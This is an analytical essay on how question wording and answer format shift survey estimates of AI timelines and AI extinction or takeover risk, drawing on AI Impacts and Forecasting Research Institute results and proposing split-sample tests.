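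A split-sample test rules out most other explanations for a gap between the answers to two versions of a question. If a survey program randomly assigns each of 2,000 researchers to one version, the two groups will have roughly similar shares of optimists, pessimists, students and professors. Any gap between their answers must then come from the difference between the versions or from chance.

A randomised wording test can't show which version of a question gets the more accurate answer. If the two versions differ in more than one way, it also doesn't show which difference mattered. Because each researcher sees only one version, a gap between the groups doesn't prove that any one researcher would contradict herself if she saw both.

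### A year or a probability

AI Impacts puts every question about the timing of an AI milestone in two formats. In its 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, half of the researchers were given a set of periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and estimated the probability of reaching the milestone within each. The other half were given probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and estimated how many years it would take for the milestone to become that likely. Each researcher kept the same format throughout.

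A consistent person would make the same forecast in both formats. Someone who thinks a milestone is 50% likely within 20 years would answer "50%" if asked how likely it is within 20 years, and "20 years" if asked how many years it will take to become 50% likely. To compare the formats, AI Impacts fitted a curve of probability over time to each person's three answers, then averaged the curves.

The main milestone was high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Across the two formats, 1,714 people answered. The average curve reached 50% after 34 years for those who gave probabilities and after 17 years for those who gave years. The gap was in the same direction in 2016 and 2022.

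AI Impacts doesn't know which format is more accurate, so it weights them equally, which gives 24 years, or 2047. It also doesn't explain why the two formats produce different answers. One guess is that people treat the numbers on the form as a hint, so a form listing 50 years makes a distant date seem sensible.

Although a factor of two is a large difference, researchers had clearly brought their forecasts forward, whichever format was better. Even the later of the two forecasts, 34 years, was sooner than the 37 years that AI Impacts got in 2022 by combining both formats.

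### Every task or every job

AI Impacts also asks about the arrival of human-level machines in two ways. Some people forecast HLMI, while others forecast the full automation of labour, when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts tells both groups to consider what is feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it. In 2023, 774 people answered the question about occupations.

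Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. The date for tasks should therefore be the same as the date for jobs, or later. In all four surveys it was decades earlier. The table combines figures from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* with those that Portfolio reports for the latest survey:

| Survey | 50% chance for every task (HLMI) | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
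|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap is much smaller at the 10% level. In 2023 the researchers gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 10% chance of full automation by 2037.

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and her colleagues say that they do not know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities:

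- Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People answering about jobs may have allowed for wars and other setbacks.
- People answering about jobs first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job that they thought would be among the last to go. Thinking through examples may have changed their forecasts.
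- People may picture physical work when they think of jobs but not when they think of tasks.
- Despite the instruction, some people may have forecast when employers would actually replace workers.
- An occupation may be more than the sum of its tasks, in which case the two questions are about different events.

The examples probably matter a lot. In the 2016 survey, researchers expected AI to write a bestseller within 26 years but to take about 80 to automate their own job, AI research. Slate Star Codex suggests that they imagined novel-writing vaguely and their own work in detail, so they saw the difficulties only in their own work. Naming a job that will be among the last to be automated encourages similarly detailed thought about the hardest case. But examples can't easily explain everything, because the same researchers expected the automation of all jobs to come another 45 years after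 that of AI research. AI Impacts could learn more by changing one thing at a time, such as by asking half of the occupation group the final question without the examples.

A reader who sees only one of the dates gets a misleading impression of how settled expert opinion is. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that people have reported the date for tasks far more widely than the date for jobs. It combines the two into a single estimate to make cherry-picking harder, but this also hides the disagreement that the test revealed.

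*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites the gap as an example of a framing effect, but mistakenly gives HLMI the easier definition from Müller and Bostrom's survey. Under that definition, the gap would need little explanation, since machines might do most jobs as well as a typical person long before they did every job better and more cheaply.

### Three questions about extinction

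Each respondent also saw one of three versions of AI Impacts' question about extinction or disempowerment, which differed in the cause and the time limit. These are the results for 2023:

| Cause in the question | Time limit | People | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | None | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
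| Future AI advances | 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

The question about control leaves out catastrophes that people cause with AI they still control, so the answers to it should be no higher than the answers to the general question, but they were higher. The medians exaggerate the difference because so many people choose round numbers, but the means also differ by about three points. Judging by the published means and spreads, chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The much smaller 2022 survey found a gap in the same direction (20.5% against 15.7%), although chance would produce one of that size about 8% of the time.

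Psychologists have found similar errors elsewhere. People sometimes rate a detailed story as more likely than a vaguer one that includes it, because the detail makes the story easier to imagine. Extinction caused by "human inability to control" AI is easier to picture than extinction caused by "future AI advances". Some researchers may also have misread the question about control as asking how likely extinction would be *if* humans could not control AI.

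The question about loss of control is the closest to a question about AI takeover, and the group that was asked it gave higher answers. The median answer to the general question is therefore not a safe upper limit on what researchers would say if asked about takeover directly.

The time limit made little difference. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 14.4% and 16.2% about 9% of the time. Perhaps researchers think that if AI destroys humanity, it will do so within a century. Or perhaps they report a general level of worry about AI without paying much attention to the deadline. The test can't distinguish these explanations, which have very different implications for anyone who wants to attach dates to the answers.

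In the 2024 survey, the general question had a mean of 18.3%, and Portfolio reports a mean of 18.2% for all three versions pooled, so the other two versions together must have averaged about the same as the general one. The wording may no longer have mattered, or higher answers to the version about control may have offset lower answers to the version with the deadline.

Adding an example to a definition made practically no difference to the answers when Grace and her colleagues asked 1,329 people how much society should prioritise AI safety research. Some people saw a definition with four examples of such research, while others saw a fifth, about finding and reducing bias in AI models. One reason may be that people chose from a short list of options, from "much less" to "much more", which leaves less room for wording to affect answers than asking for a number does.

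### Percentages and "1 in X"

The biggest effect comes from the public surveys that accompanied the 2022 tournament described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The institute asked 912 college graduates for the percentage chance of various disasters by 2100. In a follow-up survey, it showed people from the same sample ten examples of more and less likely events and asked them to complete the phrase "a 1-in-X chance". The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

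| Disaster by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", with examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

When asked for a percentage, the median graduate put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at about 2%. In the other format, the median answer was a third of the chance that a random baby will become president.

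The two formats came in separate surveys, so this was not a clean split-sample test, but that hardly matters for an effect this large. A more serious problem is that the institute changed the examples along with the answer format. People see percentages mostly in everyday settings such as elections and weather forecasts, where 1% seems tiny, but they see "1 in X" in connection with lotteries and lightning, where 1 in 50 seems alarmingly high. However, a list that runs as far as 1 in 10 million could have the same effect by itself. Randomly assigning people to four groups, each given one format with either rare or ordinary examples, would separate the two explanations.

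Neither median should be taken as what the graduates really believed, because most of them had probably never estimated the risk before. They had to make up a number on the spot, and the form gave them a hint about what kind of number would be reasonable.

The institute's experts and superforecasters did not take this test, so nobody knows how much it would have changed their answers. Grace wrote in October 2025 that she knew of only one observation of the effect. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she gives several reasons to doubt that researchers who write "5%" mean something much smaller. A researcher who thought the chance was 0.0001% but felt obliged to give a whole number would naturally choose 0% or 1%. Many researchers also gave 10%, 50% or more, and it would be odd if all of them meant tiny chances too. Researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave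 similar or slightly higher figures than those who hadn't. If seeing more examples of rare events caused people to lower their estimates sharply, those researchers would presumably have done so already.

Her point about whole numbers is weaker than it looks, because it applies equally to the graduates. They could also have written 0% or 1%, yet half of them gave at least 2% for AI and at least 5% for extinction from any cause. Her point about people who have thought about the subject is better, although some of them may have thought about it because they were already worried. Experts are also more used to working with probabilities, so the effect on them is likely to be smaller. But an effect much smaller than the one on the graduates would still matter. If the new format reduced the tournament experts' 3% by a factor of only 60, the result would be 0.05%.

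### What the tests suggest about distance judgements

The AI Impacts surveys contain one comparison that involves a distance judgement. In 2023, as in 2016, researchers estimated what share of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* extrapolates from the 2023 shares at constant speed and gets a median of 19 years to go. That is close to the 24 years from the question about tasks and far from the 93 years from the question about occupations. Since 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, allowing for acceleration would shorten the 19 years further. The comparison suggests that a fractional-progress question needn't give bizarre results, but it doesn't show how much the fractions depend on wording.

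To judge that, we have to reason from the tests of other questions. Several choices could matter.

A randomised test could vary how much the question says about the end point. Cotra's post contains two versions, and only the revised one mentions the route through the AI company. A researcher could show each version to half of a sample and ask how much of the way the attack had gone. Existing evidence points both ways. Naming a loss of control seems to have raised estimates of extinction, so naming a route to takeover might make takeover seem closer. But people who first thought about particular jobs gave much later dates for full automation, so naming a route might instead remind respondents how many steps remain.

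A test could also vary the answer format. A percentage has an obvious midpoint, which may attract people who have no firm view. An interviewer could instead ask how many more jumps of the same size would complete the path. Someone who says that one jump covered half of the distance should answer "one". An answer of "five" implies that the jump covered a sixth of the distance, or about 17%. The Forecasting Research Institute's result suggests that many people's answers to the two questions would not match.

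The question could also ask for either a feeling or an estimate. "How far does it feel as if we have come?" invites a quick impression, while "What is your best estimate?" might prompt people to list the steps. None of the tests above resembles this comparison, so there is little basis for guessing the size of the effect. The extra example of safety research changed nothing, which shows that a difference that looks important to the question's writer may not matter to the people answering it.

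A question can also ask about the path or about how far along it the world is, and people can accept an account of a path without expecting events to follow it soon. In 2023, about 300 researchers considered the argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median answer was that the argument had a 41 to 60% chance of being broadly correct. But when a similar number of researchers gave the probability of explosive progress within two years of HLMI, the median was 20%. The two questions cover different periods, so wording isn't the only possible cause of the gap. Still, a reader can find Cotra's path convincing without agreeing that the world is more than halfway along it.

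Timing is likely to matter as well. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of 89 people before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The whole audience's median estimate of the risk had been between 40% and 60%, and afterwards the median for the 89 was 70%. The study did not randomly assign people to answer before or after, and the audience heard arguments as well as vivid descriptions, so the rise could come from good reasons, strong emotions or a wish to agree with the speakers. A fairer test would ask a random half of the audience on the way in and the rest on the way out. This would remove any effect of answering the same question twice, though the arguments would still contribute to the result.

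Investigators could run a similar test on judgements of incidents like the July attack by asking half of a group of experts before they read the transcripts and half afterwards. The main difficulty would be finding enough experts. If their answers varied as much as those to the extinction questions, with a standard deviation of about 25 points, two groups of 50 would often differ by five points through chance alone, and a gap of less than about ten points would be weak evidence that the timing mattered. With 500 in each group, a gap of just over three points would be enough. There may not be 1,000 people who know enough about AI takeover to make a considered judgement, so tests on specialists could detect only large effects.

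### Remedies and what they achieved

Asking in several formats is the remedy with the most evidence. It hasn't produced a single trustworthy date for human-level AI, and giving each format equal weight is only a convention. But it shows readers how uncertain the answers are, and it identifies the conclusions that don't depend on the format, such as the shift towards earlier dates between 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts also uses its extinction questions to find a conclusion that holds across wordings. All three versions had a median of at least 5% in 2023, including the two that should get lower answers because they limit the cause or the period. Grace concludes that the median researcher puts the risk from all causes over all time at 5% or more. That conclusion is sound for these wordings, but they all asked for percentages, so their agreement doesn't show that a "1 in X" question would get similar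 answers.

Defining the end point has not been enough to make answers consistent. AI Impacts defined both HLMI and full automation in detail, and the answers still differed by decades. Definitions are still necessary, because without them nobody could tell that the answers conflicted. Where the definition appears may also matter, as it did when psychologists tested the wording of climate reports. By analogy, a question about how far away takeover is should describe the takeover in the question itself, not in a linked essay as the first version of Cotra's post did.

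AI Impacts also tests its questions on people who think aloud as they answer, and changes the wording when they misunderstand it. The suggestions about physical work and adoption came partly from these sessions, which helped to diagnose the gap between tasks and jobs but did not close it. AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical since 2016 so that it can compare results across years, but this has also preserved any flaws in them. A new question about takeover would have no earlier results to stay comparable with, so its writer could revise it freely before the first survey.

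In 2023, AI Impacts asked people to assume that HLMI would exist and to divide 100% between five kinds of long-run outcome, from extremely good to extremely bad. The average share for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9%, compared with 16.2% when people were asked only for the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment. Assuming that HLMI exists should, if anything, have raised the answer. The median was 5% in both cases, so the averages may differ because having to leave room for good outcomes restrained people who would otherwise have given very high figures. But the questions also described the outcome differently, and AI Impacts did not set them up as a randomised test, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

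A split-sample survey makes it harder to check answers to different questions against each other. No researcher saw more than one of the three extinction questions, so someone who gave loss of control a 10% chance could not notice that she would have given all AI risks 5%. An interviewer who wants one expert's considered view could ask her each version separately and then show her the versions together. For a distance judgement, the interviewer might ask the same expert, some time apart, what share of the path has been covered and what share remains. An expert who answers 60% and then 70% would have to revise at least one figure, and her explanation of which one she kept would probably be more informative than either number.
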